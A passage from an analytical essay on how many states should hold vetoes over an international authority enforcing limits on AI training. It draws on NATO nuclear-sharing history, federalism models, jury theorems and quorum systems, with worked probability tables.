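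France had tolerated West German participation until October 1964, when an agreement began to look close. It then told West Germany that joining would be an unfriendly act and threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market. The West German government was already under French pressure in a dispute over European grain prices, with a deadline that December. Britain's counter-proposal took more than a year to discuss. The Soviet Union offered Washington a non-proliferation treaty that would keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons by other means, and this idea gained support in London and Washington after China tested its first bomb.

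On 17 December 1964 President Johnson signed an order that the United States not press for a binding agreement on the MLF. He then leaked it to the *New York Times* so that the plan's supporters on his staff would have to comply. The plan stayed on the agenda into 1966 but made no further progress.

The voting rule was not the main reason the MLF failed. The West German government had accepted a rule that required American consent, and the Italian military was willing to accept unanimity. The MLF is therefore weak evidence of how a force with many vetoes would have behaved in a crisis, and better evidence of how outsiders can obstruct a shared force before it exists. France would have had no vote in the MLF, but it could make membership very damaging for West Germany, the European country that wanted it most.

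### What remains in NATO

NATO settled for consulting its members on nuclear weapons rather than requiring each one's consent to their use. The Nuclear Planning Group, set up in December 1966, lets allies discuss nuclear policy and plans, and every member except France now takes part. For much of the Cold War, NATO deliberately kept its procedure for deciding on nuclear use vague, because it wanted to consult the non-nuclear members without giving them a veto that would weaken deterrence.

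Part of the Thor arrangement survives in the American bombs stored in Europe for allied aircraft. The United States keeps custody of the bombs and only its president can release them, while the host country supplies the planes and pilots. Either government can therefore stop a mission with these bombs, but the host cannot stop the United States from using other nuclear weapons.

### What carries over to AI enforcement

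The Thor missile's two keys gave the British and American governments formally equal rights, but British personnel surrounded the American key. An official sent to cut the power at a member state's data centre would likewise be surrounded by the host's personnel. Controls built into the chips would reduce this problem, provided that the host could not tamper with them.

Speed should be a smaller obstacle for AI enforcement than it was for the MLF. Members could consult for weeks before refusing a chip licence, and even with a dangerous training run they would probably have hours rather than five minutes to decide whether to stop it. The extra time would not help if a member was unwilling to act.

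How costs are shared is likely to affect who gets a key. Kennedy expected that allies who paid little towards a nuclear force would have no real basis for demanding control of it. An AI authority would impose large costs on the few countries that make or own most of the chips, and their governments would probably ask for vetoes in return.

A deadlock would also matter more for an AI authority than it did for NATO. Because NATO could rely on the American arsenal, it could accept a fleet that might never fire. If an AI authority could not act, enforcement would fall to individual states with whatever sanctions and export controls they had, which is roughly the situation the authority is supposed to improve on.

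The main difference from an AI agreement is that no key-holder in these nuclear schemes was the intended target. West Germans had reason to fear nuclear explosions on their own soil, but the missiles were there to deter the Soviet Union, which had no vote. The closest parallel to an AI agreement is the effort to stop West Germany from building a bomb. Smith suggested that the MLF's European members promise not to make nuclear weapons. Under a side deal, the United States would keep its tactical weapons in West Germany for as long as West Germany kept that promise, "but not a day longer". The United States could have carried out this threat without a vote by the MLF's members. An AI authority might not have that option if the state it needed to restrain held a key.

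## Does a strong veto disarm the authority? The argument and its premises

An international AI authority would face the always/never dilemma in dealing with states. Its enforcement should always work against a defector and never fall on a state that has kept the rules. States would also want a way to disable the authority, which creates a second always/never dilemma. This power should always work if the authority abuses its position or falls into the wrong hands, and should never shield a defector. Nuclear command has no close equivalent, since no government gives its launch crews the power to disable the leader who commands them.

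| | Fails to work when it should | Works when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's power over states | A defector carries on unpunished | A compliant state loses its chips |
| States' power over the authority | A captured authority carries on | States disable a sound authority |

Making the authority easier to shut down protects states from abuse, because they can stop a captured authority from continuing to take compliant states' chips. But it also gives defectors a way to escape punishment, because states can disable a sound authority too.

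### Two cases with the same votes

Suppose nine states hold keys, and inspectors find signs that one of them is secretly training a model far above the compute threshold. The accused state denies it. Two of its allies will not act against it whatever the evidence, while the other six states want to stop its chip licences.

Now suppose officials loyal to one bloc have taken over the inspectorate. They report the same signs about a state that has complied, and the authority moves to cut off its chip supply. The state denies the charge. Two friendly governments believe the denial, and the other six accept the report.

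In both cases six states favour the penalty and three oppose it. A rule that only counts keys must treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. If three states can block a penalty, both the innocent state and the guilty one keep their chips. If six can impose a penalty, both lose them. Real cases would rarely produce identical votes. A captured authority might provoke five objections where a sound one provoked three, and a voting rule could use that difference.

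Aarne and Petrie (2025) raise the second case in *Part III* of a series on AI chips that can enforce rules on themselves. They consider a system in which the chips accept new rules once enough states have signed them, and warn that a large enough coalition could write a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. The coalition might do this out of political hostility or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to demand a veto for this reason.

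### The argument

If the major states got those vetoes, the authority might be unable to act against any of them. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A check on the authority is real only if it can stop the authority when its officials do not want to stop.
2. A state that can stop the authority in general can stop it when that state is the target.
3. An authority does not deter a target that can stop it.
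4. Therefore no veto gives states both safety from the authority and protection from defectors.

At least one detailed proposal includes the kind of veto the argument concerns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would have a technical body set and clarify the limits on AI development, and would let each member of an executive council veto the body's decisions. The notes describe this arrangement as a way to let the technical body decide quickly under political supervision. Unless the treaty made an exception, a council member could also veto a decision aimed at itself.

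### Does a check have to be able to stop the authority?

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defends a claim close to premise 1 in a different setting, the military use of AI research. Universities and companies produce ethics statements and impact assessments, but usually nobody involved has the formal power to halt a harmful transfer. Everyone can then disclaim responsibility while the work goes ahead. The paper proposes a legally protected veto over transfer and deployment that predefined risks would trigger.

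In the paper's toy model of a chain of six actors, each with a 95 per cent chance of coordinating with the rest, only about 13 per cent of the responsibility is enforceable. Sahoo and colleagues assume that a binding veto raises this to 100 per cent, so the model illustrates their view without testing it.

Many institutions operate without an off-switch that outsiders control. Sastry and colleagues recommend court review, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and public reports as safeguards on regulators that control computing power. They also recommend legal limits on the controls a regulator may use and the information it may demand. Member states could add pressure by withholding money or staff.

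These safeguards would probably be enough against a careless or somewhat biased authority, because its officials would still expect to obey a court and would still need next year's budget. They would do much less against a captured one. A court ruling stops a shutdown order only if the people who would carry out the shutdown obey the ruling. Inside a country, the police can eventually make an official comply, but an international court has no police. Premise 1 is therefore most convincing for a captured authority, which is the worst case and the one states would have most in mind when they asked for a veto.

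States could also avoid the problem by giving the authority less power to abuse. Aarne and Petrie describe agreements based on verification alone, in which chips produce evidence of how their owners have used them but do not enforce anything. The owner always knows what the chip is disclosing and can refuse. Governments would gain hardly any new power to restrict anyone, so they would have little need for a veto. The member states would then have to do all the punishing.

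### Can the treaty keep the switch away from the accused?

Premise 2 is easiest to accept when the target has already escaped the rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that secretly finds a flaw in the chips and uses it to free a very large number of its own chips from the limits. The other states find the flaw and write a fix, but the fix needs the signature of every major state, and the cheating state refuses to sign. It is then the only country that can ignore the limits. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make such agreements unacceptable to important states.

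The obvious remedy is recusal, where an accused state loses its vote on its own case. Only some treaties do this. In the example of the secret training run, recusal would remove the suspect's vote but leave those of its two allies. The authority could exclude the allies as well, but somebody would have to decide which states count as allies, and the accusers would have an interest in that decision.

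Recusal also does harm in the example of the captured inspectorate, because it is only as trustworthy as the process that decides who is accused. The compliant state would lose its vote just when it needed one. Worse, the officials who had taken over could remove any key-holder from a decision by accusing it of something.

Some designs make allies even more useful to a defector. Aarne and Petrie mention chips that need a signed operating licence, where a signature from any one of several major states is enough. Nobody can disable a country's chips unless all those states refuse to sign. This protects well against abuse, since one fair-minded government can keep an innocent country's chips running, but it would also let either of the suspect's allies keep the secret training run going.

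A better answer to premise 2 is to set separate voting rules for authorising single acts and for shutting down the authority. Suppose any six of the nine states can authorise a penalty and any five can shut down the authority. The suspect and its two allies are then too few to block the penalty, which takes four states, or to shut down the authority. A majority of states could still shut it down.

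So premise 2 is true of a single-state veto but can be false of a veto that belongs to a group. With a group veto, the outcome depends on how many friends a defector has compared with how many a wronged state could find. Under the rule just described, the compliant state and its two friends would have to persuade one more government to block the penalty, or two more to shut the authority down. They might succeed, because a government that sees another wrongly punished may fear being next. But if the authority picked on only one unpopular country, other governments might not feel threatened.

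The separation could also fail in practice. A group that could block every act would not need to shut the authority down, because an authority that can never act is as harmless to a defector as one that does not exist. Making the authority hard to shut down therefore achieves little if its penalties are easy to block.

### Can an authority deter a state that is able to stop it?

The target might be able to stop the authority, but only after a delay. Suppose a vote to disable the authority takes effect after 30 days, and penalties already under way continue until then. A defector could not escape the penalty by calling a vote on the day its licences lapsed. If the penalty halted its training run at once, the defector would lose a month of training and show everyone that it opposed the authority.

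The same delay would leave a compliant state without its licences for a month, which it could probably tolerate, especially if compensated. But it could not recover from 30 days of air strikes. A delay therefore suits fast penalties that the authority can reverse, and it would be a poor safeguard against an authority with military means.

Other states can also deter a defector, because a veto binds only the authority. Governments angered by the veto could stop trading with the state that used it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects the leading members to run their own verification and enforcement in parallel with the common system, so they could still punish a defector that had vetoed the authority's punishment.

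Aarne and Petrie give a simple model of this kind of deterrence, in which two blocs can either keep an agreement or race to develop AI. Keeping the agreement preserves the present balance of power and avoids the major risks, while a race ends with one winner unless a catastrophe harms both sides first. They find that both blocs could prefer to keep the agreement under fairly mild conditions: each values winning at about 1.5 times the present balance, the first to cheat has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and a race carries at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

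Some rough arithmetic shows why. Let the present balance be worth 1 and losing the race be worth 0. With no risk of catastrophe, cheating first is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, which beats staying in. A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe lowers this to about 1.01, even if catastrophe is no worse than losing. If catastrophe is even moderately worse than losing, cheating is worth less than staying in.

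In this model, the deterrent is the risk that the other bloc will find out and start racing too, not punishment by an authority. That makes early detection essential, since a training run that stayed secret for a year would be much more tempting. The model also has only two sides, so it leaves out allies who might help a defector and bystanders who might prefer not to get involved.

Strong central control can even hinder retaliation. If the rules are locked into everybody's chips, the compliant states may need a long time to free their own after they discover a cheat, and the cheat can use that time to build a lead. Under an agreement based on verification, they could respond at once. Aarne and Petrie think this probably makes verification the more stable choice, provided it addresses the risks that motivated the agreement. They make an exception for a world where a few hours of cheating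 could bring a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong. An authority deters a state less if that state might be able to stop it, but how much less depends on the size of the penalty, the odds of a successful veto and what other governments would do afterwards. The argument holds for an immediate veto held by one state that might defect. It establishes a trade-off rather than an impossibility for vetoes that are slower or need several states.

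### Older forms of the problem

Political scientists have long studied how to create an institution that is strong enough to protect people without becoming a danger to them. Peter Feaver, whose work on nuclear command gave the always/never dilemma its name, considers this the central problem of civil-military relations. A country needs armed forces that can defeat its enemies but will not turn on the society they serve. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) revisits the 1996 article that set out this "civil-military problematique". He judges that he was "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice", because thirty years of American experience have shown how much depends on norms and trust.

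In Feaver's account, the main norm for a democracy is that civilians have the right to be wrong. Officers should carry out an order even if they think it foolish, though he admits that this strains their professionalism. An AI authority could not rely on a similar norm. Governments have not accepted that six states have the right to be wrong about a seventh, and a state that believed it was falsely accused would be unlikely to switch off its data centres out of respect for the procedure.

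Economists have studied this problem in the case of property, where a government with the power to protect people's wealth also has the power to take it. Weingast (1995) argues in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that thriving markets need political institutions that credibly commit the state to respecting economic and political rights. He finds that federalism played a critical part in this commitment in England and the United States because it limited what the central government could do.

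The dilemma closest to the one facing an AI authority comes from federalism. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) ask what prevents a national government from overwhelming its member states, and what prevents the members from free-riding on each other. Tighter limits on the centre usually make free-riding easier, and limiting the members to prevent this usually means a stronger centre that is harder to resist. One of their cases is the nullification crisis of Andrew Jackson's first term as US president, when South Carolina claimed the right to void federal tariffs within its borders, which is a single-state veto in the terms used here.

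Their model starts without any central government, to find out when states need one. Each of n states can pay 1 towards a common project. Every payment produces a benefit of β, which all the states share equally. If β lies between 1 and n, they all gain when everyone pays, but each does better in the short run by letting the others pay. Suppose that all the states stop paying for good as soon as anyone shirks. Cooperation can then last if

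δ ≥ (n − β) / (β(n − 1))

where δ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. If each payment produces twice its cost (β = 2), three states need a δ of at least 0.25 and nine states need about 0.44. Larger groups have to be more patient because a shirker in a large group loses less of the benefit by not paying.

Nine reasonably patient states could therefore cooperate without a central body, but the formula assumes that everyone can see who has contributed. When they can't, cooperation is harder to sustain, and de Figueiredo and Weingast argue that a central monitor is then often worth having. So the possibility of secret training is a stronger reason for nine states to create an AI authority than the number of members.

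They then add a central government that becomes more effective as leaving the federation gets harder. This government takes more from its members when they cannot easily leave, and it treats some members worse than others. An AI authority might do the same. If chips stopped working without its approval, a country that imported all its chips would find it very hard to leave. A country with its own chip industry could prepare to leave by making chips without the lock, although Aarne and Petrie point out that no single state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. The states most exposed to abuse would therefore have the least bargaining power, and other key-holders might not feel threatened by what happened to them.

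In the model, member states can still restrain a centre if they react to abuse together, and a constitution helps by specifying in advance what they should react to. An AI treaty could do this by listing specific abuses, such as cutting off a state's chips without publishing an inspection report. Five governments would more easily agree that the authority had broken such a rule than that it had become too powerful.

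*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo 2005) argues that a federal structure lasts only if the centre and the states both have incentives to fulfil their obligations. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast 2007) shows that institutions can solve both dilemmas in some circumstances, even though easing one tends to aggravate the other. This is a reason to doubt the claim that no veto could ever work. But members of a federation usually share courts, an army and a good deal of trade, and rival nuclear powers in an AI agreement would share much less.

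### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A launch crew has to establish whether an order is authentic, not whether the president was right to give it, and everyone in the chain of command agrees on who the president is. An AI authority would have no such person. Its orders would get their legitimacy from a voting rule, and the states that lost the vote might dispute the evidence, the fairness of the vote or the authority's right to judge them.

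Most of the authority's measures would also be reversible, unlike a nuclear strike, and it could slow a country's chips before stopping them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could fall back on a baseline set of rules when their current rules expire. Small clusters could then still run anything, and larger ones could run work the states had already approved, such as using models known to be safe. This fallback would limit the damage a captured authority could do, but Aarne and Petrie consider it very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

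Because such penalties are reversible, the authority could impose them on weaker evidence and correct its mistakes later, an option a nuclear commander never has.

The third difference makes enforcement more urgent. A nuclear command system that does nothing in peacetime leaves the world as it was, but if an AI authority does nothing about a secret training run, the run continues. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues observe that somebody who obtains released weights can bypass the large computing requirements that an agreement relies on. They find no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation, where access to design information has often not been enough to build a bomb. Cutting off the chips that trained a model therefore achieves little once its weights have spread.

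If the authority misses a training run, the consequences may therefore be permanent, whereas it can reverse a mistaken licence refusal. This favours acting on suspicion, but only up to a point, because an innocent country could also lose its place in a close race after a few months without chips.

Designers could instead use a "start switch" that needs every party's signature, so that training cannot run if any party stays silent. Sastry and colleagues see this multiparty control as both diffusing and concentrating power. It does both, because no party can start a run alone but any party can block one. Sastry and colleagues think only extreme scenarios might justify it.

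Much depends on who holds the switch. For use within one country, the suggested holders are regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and they are meant to have an incentive to judge the risk accurately. An auditor that trains no models has little to gain from blocking one unfairly. Nine governments, however, would be both judges and competitors, and a country that had fallen behind could refuse to sign simply to slow the leader down.

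Aarne and Petrie mention a case for accepting such vetoes anyway. If AI development could threaten everyone's survival, perhaps it should require every major party's consent. The case is weaker if one of those parties has already found a way around the lock, because its refusal to sign then stops only the countries whose chips are still locked. In the nine-state example, the suspect could block its rivals' training runs while continuing its own in secret.

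## How many keys, and how reliable must enforcement be?

An authority can deter cheating without catching every cheat, as long as states expect to do better by complying. The more a state stands to gain by cheating, the more reliable enforcement must be. The required reliability limits the choice of voting rule, because some cheating will go unpunished if enforcement needs many signatures.

### What cheating is worth

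The two-bloc model of Aarne and Petrie from the previous section comes down to one condition. Neither bloc gains by cheating first as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning the race, on a scale where the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins if it defects first. The left-hand side is the defector's expected payoff.

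If the other bloc notices the breach at once, P(W|D) is close to 0.5. A long secret head start pushes it towards 1.

Aarne and Petrie use example values of 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom), which put the limit on P(W|D) at 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. They think verification could plausibly detect a breach fast enough that the cheat would be very unlikely to have odds that good.

Both inputs are judgements. The figure of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise between two kinds of state. U(W) would be near 1 for a state that is content with what it has, and could be from 2 to 10 for one that values every extra bit of territory and resources equally. Aarne and Petrie base the risk on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 per cent because an uncoordinated race would be more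 dangerous and could also end in lesser disasters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes 15 per cent in a similar model, which would raise the limit on P(W|D) only to 0.78.

The value of winning matters much more. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 0.56. If it is 5, the limit is 0.22, well below the even chance a state would have if its rival detected the breach immediately, so fast detection alone could not deter that state.

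Aarne and Petrie add that a high enough risk of catastrophe makes cooperation stable whatever the cheat's chances of winning. They give the threshold as P(doom) > 1/U(W), but this is a slip, because setting P(W|D) to 1 in their inequality gives P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The two expressions agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the published threshold is 0.67 and the correct one is 0.33, so the published one is too pessimistic. When U(W) is 5, the published threshold is 0.2 and the correct one is 0.8, so a reader who relied on the published one could think an agreement safe when it was not. The slip does not affect the 0.74 in their example.

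A more serious weakness is that the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If P(W|D) is 0.7 and the other values are as in their example, cheating is worth 0.945, just under the value of the agreement. But if defeat is worth 0.21 instead of 0, cheating becomes the better choice.

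Roussel and colleagues separate the two outcomes and allow catastrophe to be worse than a safe win is good, which favours restraint. If catastrophe counts as −3 in the inequality above, a state with a U(W) of 2 and a P(W|D) of 0.7 expects 0.96 from cheating and prefers to comply. A state with a U(W) of 5 would comply only if catastrophe counted as worse than −21.5. Roussel and colleagues also stress that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the actual danger.

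When the cheat's expected payoff is below 1, the two sides are in what Katzke and Futerman (2024) call a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*. Each prefers mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. Verification might then be enough without penalties, because each side only needs to see that the other is complying. When the payoff is above 1, a state would cheat even if it were certain that its rival was complying, so someone has to stop or punish it.

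### How often the authority has to succeed

As an illustration, add to Aarne and Petrie's model an authority that has a probability e of stopping the defector in time and leaving it with a payoff of 0.5, half of what it had under the agreement. Write D for the cheat's expected payoff when nobody intervenes. Deterrence then requires

0.5e + D(1 − e) < 1, or e > (D − 1) / (D − 0.5)

If P(doom) is 0.1 and P(W|D) is 0.7, D is 1.26 for a state with a U(W) of 2, and the authority has to stop such a state a little over 34 per cent of the time. For a state with a U(W) of 5, D is 3.15, and the authority has to stop it a little over 81 per cent of the time.

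A harsher penalty lowers these figures and a milder one raises them.

| What a stopped defector is left with | Required e if U(W) is 2 | Required e if U(W) is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

If the authority only ended the secret training run and let the state return to its old position, worth 1, no success rate below 100% would deter a state whose D is above 1, because the state would lose nothing by trying. Easily reversible penalties are safer for innocent states, as the previous section argued, but they must still impose a loss while they are in force.

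Rewards can also reduce how reliable enforcement must be. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state behind in AI could offer concessions to a leader that is reluctant to join. If such concessions raised the value of compliance from 1 to 1.2, the required e would fall from 0.34 to 0.08 for the state with a U(W) of 2, but only from 0.81 to 0.74 for the state with a U(W) of 5.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gets a similar result from a more detailed game about a pause in AI development. Each country receives 2.5 if both comply and 3.2 if it cheats undetected. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection makes cheating no better than complying. Dividing the three payoffs by 2.5 and putting them into the formula above gives the same figure, with 0.4 replacing 0.5 as the payoff for a caught cheat.

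At that detection rate, though, a state that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. This kind of deterrence depends on governments calculating correctly and wanting roughly what the designers think they want. To also limit a breakout's chance of success to 10 per cent, the members would have to find breaches about six times as quickly. For a technology that could do irreversible harm, this limit seems closer to what governments would mean by enforcement.

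Delay makes either standard harder to meet. In Gan's main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to secretly overtake a paused leader if it started at the beginning of the pause. If it started two years in, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries have kept adding chips. The monitoring needed to deter this roughly doubles, and by month 18.9 it costs more than the agreement is worth to its members. That point comes earlier if the response takes time to organise, at month 14.8 for a one-month delay and month 10.9 for a two-month delay. A slow vote among key-holders would add to this delay. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the effect of delay does not depend on the exact numbers.

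Gan also finds that close rivals are harder to deter. A country six months behind the leader but with as many chips could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

### What nine votes can deliver

The probability e is the chance that inspectors find the breach, the key-holders approve a response, and the response works. The voting rule sets an upper limit on e.

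In the previous section's example, three of the nine states always refuse to act against the defector. Suppose that each of the other six independently approves a justified penalty with probability 0.9, since a government may doubt the evidence, fear retaliation or fail to decide in time. Under a 5-of-9 rule, at least five of these six must approve, which happens with probability 0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or about 0.89. Under a 6-of-9 rule, all six must approve, and the probability drops to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Under a 7-of-9 rule, it is zero.

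Now suppose the accused state is innocent, and each of the nine wrongly approves the penalty with probability 0.2. The general formula for at least k approvals out of n, when each member approves with probability p, is

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. With n = 9 and p = 0.2, a 5-of-9 rule punishes the innocent state about 2 per cent of the time and a 6-of-9 rule about 0.3 per cent. If the innocent state holds one of the nine keys and naturally refuses to sign, the first figure falls to about 1 per cent.

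| Rule | Justified penalty, nobody shields the defector | Justified penalty, three states always refuse | Unjustified penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-9 | over 99.9% | 98% | 9% |
| 5-of-9 | 99.9% | 89% | 2% |
| 6-of-9 | 99% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 7-of-9 | 95% | 0% | 0.03% |
| 9-of-9 | 39% | 0% | under 0.001% |

Unanimity performs badly even when no state has bad intentions. If nine governments decide independently and each makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time, all nine will make it only 39 per cent of the time.

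In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) use the same formula to study committees that accept or reject projects. A committee that requires more approvals always accepts fewer bad projects and rejects more good ones. The best threshold depends on how reliable the members are, how common good and bad projects are, and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

For an AI authority, the best threshold also depends on how many member states would shield a defector. Suppose that justified and unjustified cases are equally common and the two mistakes equally harmful. If no state shields defectors, a 6-of-9 rule produces the fewest errors. If three states do, 4-of-9 is best, because it misses under 2 per cent of defectors, while 5-of-9 misses 11 per cent. A treaty has to set the threshold before anyone knows how many states will shield a defector.

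The table also shows how much the voting rule reduces e. One of Aarne and Petrie's proposals is to test a random one in a thousand finished chips for tampering, which would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. If the key-holders then approved a penalty 89 per cent of the time and the penalty always worked, e would be 0.56. That would deter the state with a U(W) of 2 but not the state with a U(W) of 5. To deter the second state under a 5-of-9 rule, detection and the penalty together would have to succeed about 92 per cent of the time. Under a 6-of-9 rule, even perfect detection and a penalty that always worked would not deter it, because the vote fails 47 per cent of the time.

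More key-holders would reduce both kinds of error if each added a judgement of its own. With 27 states in the same proportions, including nine that always refuse, a 14-of-27 rule would approve a justified penalty 97 per cent of the time and an unjustified one about 0.02 per cent of the time. Both rates are better than under 5-of-9. Sah and Stiglitz observe that if evaluation cost nothing, a committee could reach perfect decisions just by adding members. Evaluation is expensive for governments, since few have the satellites, agents and engineers to investigate a foreign data centre themselves.

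### When the voters share their evidence

All these figures assume independence, meaning that a state is just as likely to make a mistake whether or not another state makes the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why this rarely holds. Even voters who never speak to each other have usually seen the same evidence and learned the same ways of interpreting it, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and on many expert panels. It would be normal in an AI authority too, where most members would vote on one inspection report or on intelligence supplied by one or two powerful states.

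The effect on innocent states could be large. Suppose the shared report is badly misleading in one case out of eight, and each state then approves the unjustified penalty with probability 0.9. In the other seven cases, each approves it with probability 0.1. Each state still errs 20 per cent of the time on average, but under a 5-of-9 rule the states now punish the innocent state almost 13 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent.

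Raising the threshold from 6-of-9 to 7-of-9 only lowers the error rate from 12.4 to 11.8 per cent, and enlarging the body to 27 states leaves it at about 12.5 per cent. Requiring more signatures would also make it easier for a defector's friends to block a justified penalty. An authority in this position would do more for innocent states by funding a second inspection team, with its own sources and methods, than by adding keys.

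Capture of the inspectorate is an extreme form of shared error. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies an ancient Jewish rule that required a capital court to acquit if all its judges voted to convict, and explains the rule as a defence against capture. Honest judges who assess a case separately will seldom all agree, whereas a court under outside control returns the verdict its controller wants, so unanimity is a warning sign of capture.

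Even a small probability of capture has this effect. If nine judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, and there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody controls the whole bench, Dewan's formula makes an eight-to-one vote for conviction about 16,000 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one, but a unanimous vote for conviction only about 14 times as likely.

An AI treaty could treat unanimity as suspicious without automatically acquitting the accused state. For example, it could require a fresh inspection whenever every state except the accused approves a penalty at once. This would not help against a bloc that held a standing majority and let the minority dissent. Dewan makes the same exception for packed constitutional courts.

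The voting rule may also change how voters behave. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show that a unanimity rule can lead to many wrongful convictions as well as many wrongful acquittals. Under unanimity, a juror's vote to convict makes a difference only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore reason that the other eleven must have seen something, and vote with them. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replies that the rule does much better once a model allows for mistrials and discussion among jurors. Governments would certainly talk before voting, so Coughlan's model is probably closer to their situation. But unlike ordinary jurors, they would have interests in the outcome, and neither model covers a voter who wants the guilty party to escape.

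### How many states should be able to disable the authority

Let j be the number of states that the shutdown rule requires to disable the authority. If d states are shielding a defector, they must not be able to disable a sound authority on their own, so j has to be at least d + 1. If c states side with a captured authority, the remaining n − c must be able to disable it, so j can be at most n − c. A workable rule therefore satisfies

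d + 1 ≤ j ≤ n − c

and one exists only if d + c is smaller than n.

If three of nine states would shield the defector and four would side with a captured authority, j can be 4 or 5. If five would side with the captured authority, j must be 4. If six would, no value works, because j would have to be at least 4 and at most 3. This last situation is the earlier example, in which the votes are identical in both cases.

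A single-state veto over the authority's existence means j = 1. This gives the best possible protection against capture, because one honest state can end the abuse. But the lower limit then requires d = 0, so the rule only suits an agreement in which no key-holder will ever defect or be willing to protect a defector.

The rules in this range can work if every other state judges correctly, but mistakes narrow the range. Suppose each state outside a captured authority's camp votes to disable it with probability 0.9, and each state that isn't shielding a defector mistakenly votes to disable a sound authority with probability 0.2. The table compares nine states with few bad actors (c = 2, d = 1) and with many (c = 4, d = 3).

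| States needed to disable (j) | Captured authority disabled, c = 2 | Sound authority disabled, d = 1 | Captured authority disabled, c = 4 | Sound authority disabled, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.7% | 20% | 92% | 74% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 59% | 34% |
| 6 | 85% | 1% | 0% | 10% |

Setting j to 5 or 6 is reasonable when there are few bad actors, but every option is poor when there are many. A rule at the very edge of the range works only if nobody makes a mistake. If j is 4, for example, the three states shielding the defector need only one confused government to join them, and among six there probably is one. The error rate of 0.2 may be too high for a decision as drastic as closing the authority, but the pattern would hold at a lower rate.

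Repeated votes increase the risk of disabling a sound authority. If each vote carried a 6 per cent risk and the mistakes were independent, a defector who could call ten votes would have about a 44 per cent chance of disabling the authority at least once. The treaty would need to limit how often members can bring the motion.

### Lost keys and conflicting orders

Key-holders can also fail for non-political reasons. The International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election because one of three trustees had lost their share of the decryption key, and the system needed all three shares to reveal the result, as reported in Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association had chosen this 3-of-3 rule so that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. A 2-of-3 rule would have survived the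 loss but would have allowed such collusion.

Computer scientists have worked out how many failures such systems can survive. They usually study databases kept on several machines, some of which may crash, send false messages, or send different messages to different recipients. A quorum is any group of machines large enough to make a decision. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) sets out two conditions, which it credits to Malkhi and Reiter. Whichever machines are faulty, at least one quorum must contain only working machines, and any two quorums must share at least one working machine.

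Translated into keys, suppose up to f of the n key-holders may misbehave. They might refuse to sign anything, so the others must be able to reach the threshold without them:

k ≤ n − f

They might also sign two conflicting orders. Two groups of k signers drawn from n states have at least 2k − n members in common. If that overlap could consist entirely of misbehaving states, both orders could be valid. It therefore has to contain at least one more state than f:

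2k − n ≥ f + 1

With four states, one of which may misbehave, the first condition requires k to be at most 3. The second requires 2k − 4 to be at least 2, so k must be at least 3. Only a 3-of-4 rule meets both conditions. If one state disappears, the other three can still act. Any two different groups of three share two members, and at least one of those two is honest and will not sign two conflicting orders.

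This depends on signatures that nobody can forge. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives a stricter condition for systems in which faulty machines can misreport what was decided. Any two quorums must share at least 2f + 1 members, where f is the number of faulty machines the system must tolerate. Four states would then be too few to tolerate one that misbehaves, and five would need a 4-of-5 rule.

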